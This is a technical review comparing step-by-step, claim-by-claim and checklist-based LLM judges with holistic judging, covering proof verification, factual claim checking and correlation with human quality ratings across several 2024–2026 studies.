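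One example comes from a solution to an IMO 2024 problem. An early result shows that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if all nonzero elements of *S* had the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} contains no number together with its negative, yet its elements have different signs. The rewritten proof places the early result and the lemma's argument side by side in one short call to the judge, which caught the error.

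The team tested the method on Hard2Verify, a set of competition proofs, using GPT-5.4 mini. The baseline judge read the whole solution in one call and gave a verdict on every step. After eight runs, both methods had flagged about 90% of the wrong steps, but the rewriting method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

The most useful part of the study for the question of splitting is a set of variants that each change one part of the method:

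| Variant | Result on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| Rewritten proof, checked in a single call | better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
| Original proof, one call per step, whole solution visible | fewer false alarms than the baseline, but many more missed errors |
| Original proof, one call per step, only that step visible | worse than the previous variant on both counts |
| Full method without the calibrator's own judgement | worse than the baseline |

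With one call per step, the judge needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the baseline found in one call. Part of this gap may come from Hard2Verify's rule that a step resting on an earlier error is also wrong. A judge that reads the solution once can find the first error and mark every step that depends on it, while a judge called separately for each step has to find that error again each time.

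Rewriting the proof helped even when a single call then checked the whole rewritten version. The poor result without the calibrator is consistent with rejecting a proof if any step is flagged, because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. The variants suggest that clearly stated premises and a filter for false alarms helped more than the number of calls.

### Longer proofs and newer judges

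A judge that checks a whole proof has more text to search when the proof is long, so narrow checks should have a larger advantage on research papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific lemma or theorem, which gave them 109 known errors. The rewriting method found more of these errors than a judge that read the whole paper, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. The advantage held for the nano, mini and full-size versions of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini.

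They also ran GPT-5.5, the newest judge in these comparisons, on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, the rewriting method found 66% of these errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. The share of objections that were right was nearly the same, at 77% for the rewriting method and 76% for the ordinary judge. They also used GPT-5.5 to determine which objections matched the referees' reports. Repeating the block checks raised the share of errors found to 71%, while repeating the ordinary check hardly helped.

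*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a similar gap on a set of 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. A global judge caught 8 of the invalid proofs, and an agent that checked every step caught all 10. The two that the global judge missed contained false mathematical claims within a tidy, plausible argument, and the judge was unfamiliar with the mathematics involved. The agent had to trace each outside result that a step relied on, which isn't required to form a general impression of a proof. Ten invalid proofs are too few to estimate how often step-level checking catches errors that a global judge misses.

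Newer models are still unreliable at scoring whole proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on solutions to the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad 2025. They planted errors in correct reference solutions that should lower the grade by a known number of points, which gave 48 solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. The kappa between two experts was 0.76.

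No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the official marking scheme in the prompt. In single attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode on averaged 0.63, GPT-5 0.56 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.47. Without those aids, their scores fell to 0.40, 0.44 and 0.37. With the marking scheme, GPT-5's grades were about one point too high on average and Gemini 3 Pro's about 1.4 points too high, as one would expect if they overlooked planted errors. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts slightly better without the marking scheme, and the team found that such small models often failed to follow the reference solution.

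The study did not test step checks, but its results show that a narrower question can help with grading too. In the team's method, the model first writes a case for each grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks one grade and rates how fair it is, returning most often to the grades that look promising. This raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings with the best prompt. Agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66.

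PRMs did not help in that study. Ospanov and colleagues had two PRMs and two outcome reward models each pick the best of 16 gradings written by a judge. Across four judges, agreement with the experts averaged 0.37 to 0.38 for the PRMs and 0.36 to 0.38 for the outcome models, compared with 0.42 for a majority vote over the same gradings. Choosing among written gradings is an unusual task for a PRM, so these results are weaker evidence of how well PRMs check proofs than the Hard2Verify results are.

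### When step checks are worth the cost

Step checks add little on problems the model already solves easily. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, had open-weight models rewrite solutions as explicit steps and then either certify an answer or decline to give one. On AIME 2025, a hard competition, certification raised accuracy on the answers given by 46 percentage points, but the system answered only 21% of attempts. On MATH-500, where the models already got nearly everything right, accuracy rose by at most 5 points, and the system declined to answer an additional 13% to 27% of attempts.

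Rewriting can also fail before any judging starts. In a sample of 88 problems from the same study, 52 ended because the model could not build a valid chain of steps. A system that treats such failures as errors in the proof would reject many sound solutions. *FaithSieve* (2026) translates parts of a proof into the formal language Lean so that a computer can check them, and it sensibly treats a check that runs out of time as inconclusive.

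Certified answers did not always have valid proofs. Gupta and colleagues found that 88% of the answers matched the answer key, but other language models accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified proofs. Those models are not a very reliable standard, since pairs of open-weight models auditing the proofs agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict.

A known final answer makes checking a proof easier for a cheaper judge. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first compared each solution's final answer with the known one, then had gpt-oss-120B check that every step followed from something already established. This filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after the team had settled the disagreements by hand. They chose problems with final answers because they consider only the strongest models reliable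 on open-ended proofs, and those models are too expensive to run at scale.

Step checks are therefore most useful when a strong judge reads a long or difficult proof and something filters its objections. For a judge of GPT-5-mini's strength, checking the whole proof, then its halves and quarters, finds many more errors than a single reading, at a little over twice the cost. A separate call for every step is a poor default, because it costs more than a single call that labels all the steps and found fewer errors in the one direct test. A weak judge will probably either approve step after step, as Llama-3.3-70B did, or raise mostly nonsensical objections, as Qwen3-30B did under strict checking. Switching to a stronger judge or allowing more reasoning is likely to help more than asking narrower questions.

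## Does checking claims one by one beat judging a factual answer whole?

Factual answers seem better suited to narrow questions than proofs are, because a biography can get a birthplace wrong and still be right about everything else. Many fact-checking systems check each claim separately. Whether this beats judging the whole answer at once depends on whether omissions count as errors, what evidence the judge gets for each claim, and how well a model splits the text into claims.

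### How claim-by-claim checking works

Suppose a model writes about the Sydney Harbour Bridge: "Construction started on 28 July 1923 and it opened in 1930." A typical system handles the sentence in five stages:

1. A model splits it into two claims, "construction started on 28 July 1923" and "it opened in 1930".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, here by naming the bridge in both. Researchers call this decontextualization.
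3. A search finds evidence for each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A judge compares each claim with its evidence. It should pass the first claim and fail the second, because the bridge opened in 1932.
5. A program combines the verdicts. The sentence scores 1/2 if the program takes an average, and fails under a reject-if-any rule.

Some judges can also mark the evidence for a claim as inconclusive. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) labels each claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information", and flags an answer unless every claim is labeled "supported".

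Much of this procedure goes back to *FActScore*. The team behind it chose claims over sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A judge has to call such a sentence "partly supported", which is subjective, or fail it for one wrong detail. For an answer *y* that contains the set of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{I}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

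where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. The formula gives every claim equal weight. It also assumes that the source clearly supports each claim or clearly doesn't, and that the source never contradicts itself. Short biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, and on them human annotators gave the ChatGPT of 2023 a score of 58%.

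The team also built an automatic version, which estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. It could be less accurate on single claims, because passing a false claim and failing a true one cancel out in the average. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, works the same way but searches Google for each claim, according to *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026).

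A FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. It doesn't measure completeness (also called recall), the share of the required information that the answer contains. An answer that gave only the starting date of the bridge would score 100%. The formula also leaves out refusals, so the 14% of biography requests that ChatGPT declined didn't lower its score.

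### What a list of claims leaves out

Zhang tested how much this matters. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four sets of instructions of similar detail, each used in a single call:

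- Split the answer: list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference.
- Rubric: judge the whole answer on correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style bias, without listing claims.
- Split the reference: list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other answer was false, typically a common misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. For these two, the second answer contained only half of the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of labels that each judge got right:

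| Dataset | Judge | Split the answer | Rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
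| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, the rubric beat splitting the answer by 7 to 16 points. Splitting the reference beat the rubric by 12.5 to 21 points but used 28% to 29% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer beat the rubric by 0.5 to 3 points. A fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran only the first two designs and showed the same pattern on all three datasets.

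Nearly all of the ASQA gap comes from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 labeled 16% of them as partial when it split the answer, 47% with the rubric and 87% when it split the reference. For example, one question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 and added that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928, while the incomplete answer gave only the first date. Opus 4.6 returned "supported" when it split this answer, but "partially supported" when it used the rubric or split the reference. A list of the answer's claims can't include the arch date because the answer never mentions it.

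The judge still has the reference, though, and can detect an omission without listing anything. On QAMPARI, judges that split the answer still recognized 87% to 95% of the half-length lists. A missing name in a list is probably easier to spot than a missing detail in a paragraph.

A misconception appears in the answer itself, so listing the answer's claims exposes it. For the TruthfulQA question of which side of the road you have to drive on, the reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the false answer was the right-hand side. Opus 4.6 rated the false answer partially supported under the rubric, but unsupported when it split the answer into claims.

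On ASQA, every judge was less accurate when both texts were split than when only the reference was, even though splitting both used more tokens than any other design.

### How far that comparison reaches

The rubric included an instruction to consider completeness, but the main prompt for splitting the answer did not. To check whether this explained the gap, Zhang tried other wordings on 50 ASQA answers. Even with a prompt that asked for completeness, Opus 4.6 got 78% right when it split the answer, compared with 88% to 94% under three versions of the rubric.

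The format of the reply may matter more. In another check on 50 ASQA answers, the judge followed the rubric but had to fill in the claim lists from the answer-splitting prompt. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, close to the 78% and 58% they reached when splitting the answer. All four prompts also put the verdict before the lists of claims, so a judge that fills in the fields in that order, without reasoning beforehand, decides before it has listed any claims. Zhang's results may therefore understate the accuracy of a system that checks every claim before deciding.

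The labels matter too. An incomplete ASQA answer can be correct in everything it says, and some people would simply call it right. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by factual correctness, and nine ASQA answers changed from partially supported to supported. One of them gave December 6, 1865 as the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The reference also covered the amendment's passage earlier that year, which the question had not asked about. Each cell shows how many of the 60 verdicts were right under the original labels, then under the new ones:

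| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

The new labels reverse the order of the three designs for every judge. Splitting the answer leads the rubric by only one or two verdicts, and one person assigned the labels, so this is not good evidence that splitting the answer is better. It does show a problem with splitting the reference, which turns every detail of the reference into a requirement. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote their own answers to 50 ASQA questions, the judges that split the reference passed only 19% to 36% of those answers. Some of the answers were incomplete, but nobody checked how many.

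A developer should first decide whether an answer must contain everything in the reference. If it must, as with a list of drug interactions, the judge should split the reference into claims and check each one. If the reference is background that may go beyond the question, splitting it will lead the judge to fail good answers, and a rubric for the whole answer is an easy place to start.

### Matching evidence to each claim

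Zhang's judges received a short reference that contained everything they needed. Fact-checking systems usually have to work from longer documents, and often check a single compound statement instead of a whole answer. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 such statements, all rumours that spread on Twitter during news events. A model split them into 1,169 claims. Annotators gave each claim a verdict and marked the passages in news articles that supported it.

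Qwen3-14B had to decide whether each rumour was true or false, leaving out those that nobody had resolved. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the ordinary F1 for true rumours and the ordinary F1 for false ones:

| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The claims as well, with all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| The claims as well, each with its own passages | 0.549 |
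| The claims and their correct verdicts, with all the evidence repeated | 0.587 |
| The claims and their correct verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.627 |

Splitting the rumour into claims, each with its own evidence, helped only when the judge also received the correct verdict on every claim. Without those verdicts, which a working system would have to predict, the judge did worse than one that read the rumour whole. The team's conclusion that splitting helps when each claim comes with its own evidence is therefore broader than the table supports.

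When Qwen3-14B predicted the verdicts itself, the final score was 0.596 with matched passages and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These figures come from a smaller test set, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the table. They suggest that matched evidence limits the damage from wrong verdicts. But people selected the passages, and an automatic search would probably match them less well.

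Repeating the same evidence also did not help on two other datasets, where the judge received the claims without verdicts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, a change within the noise, and from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives several sources per statement.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a claim judge should answer "unverified" when in doubt. They compared Qwen3-14B with a smaller graph-based model that gave this answer for 35% of claims, against 16% for Qwen. The smaller model judged claims less accurately, yet with matched passages its final score was 0.584, close to Qwen's 0.596. Its scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so this is only weak evidence that caution helps.

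### Large gains in one study, small losses in another

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting "explicitly mixed". Two studies show how far apart the results can be. Tran and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to compare statements with evidence. They tested it on whole statements, on claims from their own splitting method, and on claims from a splitting prompt in the style of *FActScore*. The table gives the percentage of statements judged correctly:

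| Dataset | Whole statement | Their own splitting | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

Their own method gained between 0.2 and 25.8 points. FEVER statements mostly contain a single fact, so there is little to split, while SciFact statements often bundle several findings. One says that a gene variant increases production of one protein, increases a chemical change in another, and delays the loss of certain nerve cells. A false version replaces "delays" with "causes". The judge passed both versions when it checked each one whole, presumably because the evidence supported the other two findings. After splitting, it rejected the false claim about nerve cells.

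Part of the SciFact gain may come simply from the judge rejecting more statements, which a reject-if-any rule makes it do. Of the 188 statements, 124 are false, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 66% of the time, well above the 54% for judging statements whole. The paper describes its rule as a majority vote in one place and as a form of reject-if-any in another. Its accuracy figures don't separate false alarms from missed errors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

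Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, instead found a slight loss from checking claims one by one. Huang tested seven specialized judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which a judge decides whether a document supports a statement. They were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance and detection rates. The best judge, MiniCheck-FT5, scored 74.7% on whole statements, 73.3% when GPT-4 split them into claims and 72.4% when Huang's own model did. GPT-4's splits helped three of the seven judges, hurt three and left one unchanged. The splits from Huang's model hurt all seven.

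Huang blames the loss on this test's rule of rejecting a statement if any of its claims is rejected, because splitting also produces minor claims that are hard to verify and so causes false alarms. These false alarms count heavily in balanced accuracy, since half of the score depends on how many true statements the judge passes.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Splitting helps most when a statement bundles several findings and the judge does badly on the whole statement, as on SciFact. It helps little when the statement is simple or the judge already handles it well. In those cases, a strict combination rule rejects more statements because there are more claims to fail. The extra rejections look like an improvement on a test set full of false statements but like a loss under balanced accuracy. The quality of the splits also matters. With the same judge, FActScore-style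 splitting did worse than no splitting on three of the five datasets, by almost 20 points on CovidFact.

### How finely to split

Tran and colleagues suspect that the FActScore-style prompt splits too finely. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, offer more direct evidence. They compared several ways of splitting text, with results averaged over six test settings that range from single sentences to long chatbot answers:

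| Way of splitting | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore prompt, which extracts only checkable claims | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| DyDecomp, which learns when to split from the judge's confidence | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Their own trained 8B model | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The methods that produced a middling number of claims did best, but this doesn't show that eight is the right number, because the methods also differ in how well they word the claims, and DyDecomp used different models. The study also didn't test a judge that reads the text whole. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, estimating how far to trust each part of an answer, in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

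On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, splitting too little made the judge miss most of the unsupported answers. With DyDecomp's coarse claims, it caught only 8% of them and passed 94% of the supported ones, for a balanced F1 of 15%. With claims from the team's own model, about 31 per answer, it caught 50% of the unsupported answers and passed 61% of the supported ones, for a balanced F1 of 55%.

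Even that is barely better than guessing, and no method in the study got above 57% balanced accuracy on these answers. Dozens of claim verdicts are hard to turn into a reliable pass or fail for a long text. A list of the failed claims, with the evidence against each, is probably more useful to a reader.

### Errors in the split itself

*Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that when a model splits an answer into claims badly, the overall result can be wrong even if every verdict on the claims is correct. For instance, the model may correct a mistake while splitting. Huang gives the example of an answer with the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitting model writes the correct date into the claim, the judge passes it, and the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

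Models also drop qualifications. Tran and colleagues found that the FActScore-style prompt lost the number from "1,000 years" and turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief. *EvoTrustRAG* uses a splitting prompt with instructions to preserve dates, quantities and negation but leave out hedges. A model that followed this literally could turn "the bridge may have opened in 1930" into "the bridge opened in 1930", and the judge would then fail a claim the answer never made.

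Relations between facts can disappear in the same way. Tran and colleagues' prompt splits "A because B" into A and B. If both are true but unrelated, the judge passes both claims without checking whether B caused A. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model first find the checkable part of a sentence, then make it self-contained and note relations such as cause, time and attribution before writing the claims.

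Making a claim self-contained means adding context, and every added detail could be wrong. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this conflict. Its method leaves the short claims unchanged and compares the evidence found for each one with the full original statement.

Splitting an answer into too many claims can distort its score even if each claim is accurate. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators rate splits of 429 sentences. The FActScore prompt scored close to zero on uniqueness because its claims overlapped. It also produced trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". If an answer makes one true claim and one false one, its precision is 50%. Adding three trivial truths to the split raises precision to 80%, although the answer hasn't changed.

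Splitting claims too little also causes errors. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, found that splitting improved verdicts overall, but it documents wrong verdicts from both kinds of mistake. In one case the model split a claim too finely, and in another the search returned too little evidence because the model had left a compound claim whole.

A developer can check for many of these errors before looking at any verdicts. For *WiCE* (2023), a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, annotators compared the claims split from each sentence with the original. They judged whether every claim conveys the original correctly and whether the claims together cover all of its information. The first check would catch the corrected birth date, and the second would catch the missing "because". Neither would catch the trivial claims, so it also helps to count how many claims repeat each other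 or tell the reader nothing.

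## Do yes/no checklists match human ratings better than overall scores?

Whether a summary is coherent or an essay is well argued can't be checked against a source, so researchers test judges of these qualities against human ratings. Yes/no checklists match these ratings better than broader scores in some studies, mainly with weaker judges, and worse in others. The results depend partly on whether the human graders also worked through separate criteria.

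### From a quality to a list of questions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, break each quality of a text into yes/no questions, about 25 per quality for summaries. The method has five steps:

1. People divide the quality into parts. For the fluency of a summary, these are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write a few seed questions for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A yes always counts in the text's favor.
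3. GPT-4o adds more questions. Some cover new ground, such as whether every sentence is complete, and others are more specific, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly.
4. A model removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different quality, or would earn a worse text a yes.
5. The judge answers several related questions in one call, and the score is the share of yes answers. Fifteen out of 20 gives 0.75.

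People choose the parts because models tended to mix up qualities such as coherence and fluency.

*Ask, Don’t Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduced BinEval, which needs no human-written questions. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* explains that a model turns the task description into a list of requirements, then turns each requirement into yes/no questions and groups the questions by the quality they test. The judge answers each question independently. The score for each quality is again the share of yes answers, and the overall score is the share across all questions. A quality with ten questions therefore counts twice as much in the overall score as one with five, even if readers don't care about it more.

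Automatically generated questions may also be too lenient. Asgari and colleagues cite evidence that model-written rubrics are longer, more detailed, and more skewed toward high scores than human-written ones.

### Correlation with human ratings

Both teams compared their checklists with G-Eval, a widely used method that asks the judge for one rating per quality, such as a 1-to-5 rating for coherence. They therefore tested many narrow questions against one broad question about the same quality, rather than against a single grade for the whole text.

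Lee and colleagues ran 12 judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries with human ratings, and on Topical-Chat, which contains rated chatbot replies. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Each cell gives the result for G-Eval, then for the checklist:

| Judge | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
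| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.47 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.55 |

The checklist matched human ratings better than G-Eval did for all 12 judges on SummEval and for 10 of them on Topical-Chat. Most of the average gain comes from judges that did badly with G-Eval. The three judges that already reached 0.50 on SummEval with G-Eval gained only 0.01 to 0.03. All 12 judges are now old models, and current ones may gain even less.

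Some of the improvement may come from the scale. A single rating from 1 to 5 leaves many texts tied, while a list of 25 yes/no questions can produce 26 different scores. Fewer ties can raise a rank correlation. The answer format can also shift the scores. In *Judge Circuits*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) report that the same model grades systematically differently when it gives a 1-to-5 rating than when it gives a true/false label.

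Removing the questions that GPT-4o added to CheckEval's seed questions lowered the average correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on Topical-Chat. A developer who writes a few good questions by hand may therefore get most of the benefit.

BinEval had the best average correlation on SummEval, at 0.563, with a Claude model as the judge. The main G-Eval comparison used GPT-4, so the choice of model could explain part of the difference. However, NotesByLex reports that BinEval also beat G-Eval when the judge was the open-weight model gpt-oss. BinEval's largest gain on SummEval was on consistency, which measures whether the summary is faithful to its source.

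G-Eval still did better on relevance. Cho and colleagues also used the questions on which the judge disagreed with people to rewrite its prompt. This improved the correlation with human ratings for the other three qualities but not for relevance. Judging relevance requires comparing the points a summary includes with everything it leaves out, which is hard to break into independent questions.

### Agreement among judges is not agreement with people

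CheckEval's larger effect was on how well judges agreed with each other. Lee and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Across all 12 judges, alpha rose by 0.39 on both datasets, from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. The paper's headline gain of 0.45 matches the average gain on SummEval within four groups of similar judges.

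Judges can rank texts similarly and still have low agreement, because one may be harsher and give a 3 where another gives a 4. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 language models on essays and found that differences in severity accounted for 17% of the variation in scores. In the CheckEval study, the large judges had an alpha of only 0.05 when using G-Eval on SummEval, yet each one's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.40 or higher. Yes/no questions leave less room for differences in severity, which helps developers who may have to replace one judge with another.

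Judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models and a classifier called Jev with human graders. On essays by language learners, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38 between two judges and 0.18 between a judge and the human labels. On chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. The judges had the same criteria and answer options, but people may have applied conventions that the criteria did not state.

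Lee and colleagues checked whether people and judges agree when both use the checklist. Three people answered the full list for 20 summaries, and their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with those of three large judges. The people's scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings of the same summaries. So a checklist judge may differ from human ratings partly because checklists and ratings measure somewhat different things, even when people do both. The sample is small, and the team chose summaries of widely varying quality, which tends to raise correlations.

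### When a single rubric did better

Educators distinguish between holistic scoring, where a grader gives a text one overall score, and analytic scoring, where the grader scores each trait separately. The difference also matters for language model judges, because a benchmark's human scores come from one procedure or the other.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five methods:

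- Single rubric: the judge reads the full scoring guide and gives one score in one call.
- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the guide into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, with weights tuned on 85 model-written examples.
- List of items: the judge checks one required item per call, and a program adds up the yes answers.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the guide in more detail before the judge uses it.
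- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the error on model-written examples.

The tests of these methods used four sets of texts that people had graded. PERSUADE contains 235 school essays, and HarmBench contains 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, with up to 22 required items each. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence.

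The table shows the average distance from the human score as a percentage of the scale, first for the single rubric and then for the separate criteria or items. Lower percentages mean closer agreement with the human score.

| Benchmark | Narrow method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | criteria decomposition | 13.4 → 13.6 | 11.9 → 15.5 | 12.8 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 16.7 | 13.6 → 18.0 |
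| HarmBench | criteria decomposition | 9.8 → 23.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 13.3 → 38.7 |
| BioTAQ | list of items | 12.0 → 14.4 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 26.3 → 15.5 |
| TwistDNA | list of items | 3.8 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 | 10.5 → 13.1 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Criteria decomposition did worse for every model on both benchmarks where the team tried it. The loss on HarmBench is the clearest result in the table. Each human grader on HarmBench scored a response between 0 and 1, with 0 for a refusal, and the benchmark score is the sum of three grades. A weighted sum of many criteria probably gives partial credit to responses that people would call either harmful or harmless. On PERSUADE, the expert graders had used a holistic rubric, so the single-rubric judge followed the same procedure they did.

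Checking one item per call helped the three weaker models on BioTAQ and hurt the two stronger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble tracking many requirements in one prompt. The experts had graded BioTAQ answers against lists of items, which may favor this method. The confidence intervals for the two methods overlap for every model on BioTAQ and TwistDNA, so the pattern could be due to chance. On PERSUADE, three of the five losses for one item per call are clear.

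Criteria decomposition also tuned the weights on artificial examples, and Dev and colleagues think this tuning did not carry over to the real texts. The losses therefore do not come from separate criteria alone. Other attempts to improve on the original guide also did badly in some tests. Metaprompting had an error of 44% to 52% on HarmBench, and prompt optimization raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 12% to 33%.

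### A large gain on legal answers

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for separate criteria. Its method, DeCE, grades an answer to a legal question for precision and recall against an expert's reference answer. The precision check works as in *FActScore*, with the reference as the source. For recall, a model extracts criteria from the part of the reference that lists required information, and the judge checks whether the answer meets them.

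In the paper's example, an answer about medical malpractice in Minnesota makes six claims, of which the reference supports four. It also meets three of four required criteria. Precision *P* is therefore 0.67 and recall *R* is 0.75. The team combines the two into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight because omissions matter in legal work and a correct answer may cite authorities that are missing from the reference:

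$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}=\frac{5\times 0.67\times 0.75}{4\times 0.67+0.75}\approx 0.73$$

DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with legal experts' scores, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall rating from 0 to 4. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the reference answer. But the experts' scores were also F2 scores, based on their own checks of precision and recall. The result therefore shows that a model can reproduce a detailed grading procedure, but it doesn't show that the model's score is closer to an expert's overall opinion of the answer. The choice of F2, which emphasizes recall, may also help DeCE, since the team emphasized recall partly because DeCE matched the experts better on it than on precision.

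Another baseline, G-Eval, reached 0.42 when asked to rate precision and recall separately. RAGChecker, which splits both the answer and the reference into claims, reached only 0.38. Splitting alone therefore does not explain DeCE's advantage. DeCE's recall criteria cover only what the reference marks as required, while RAGChecker counts every claim equally.

These criteria were also fairly reliable. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the model extracted and changed about 12%, mostly to make the wording more precise or to allow other valid precedents. So a model can write most of the checklist when an expert reference already marks what an answer must contain.

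### Does the overall score come from the parts?

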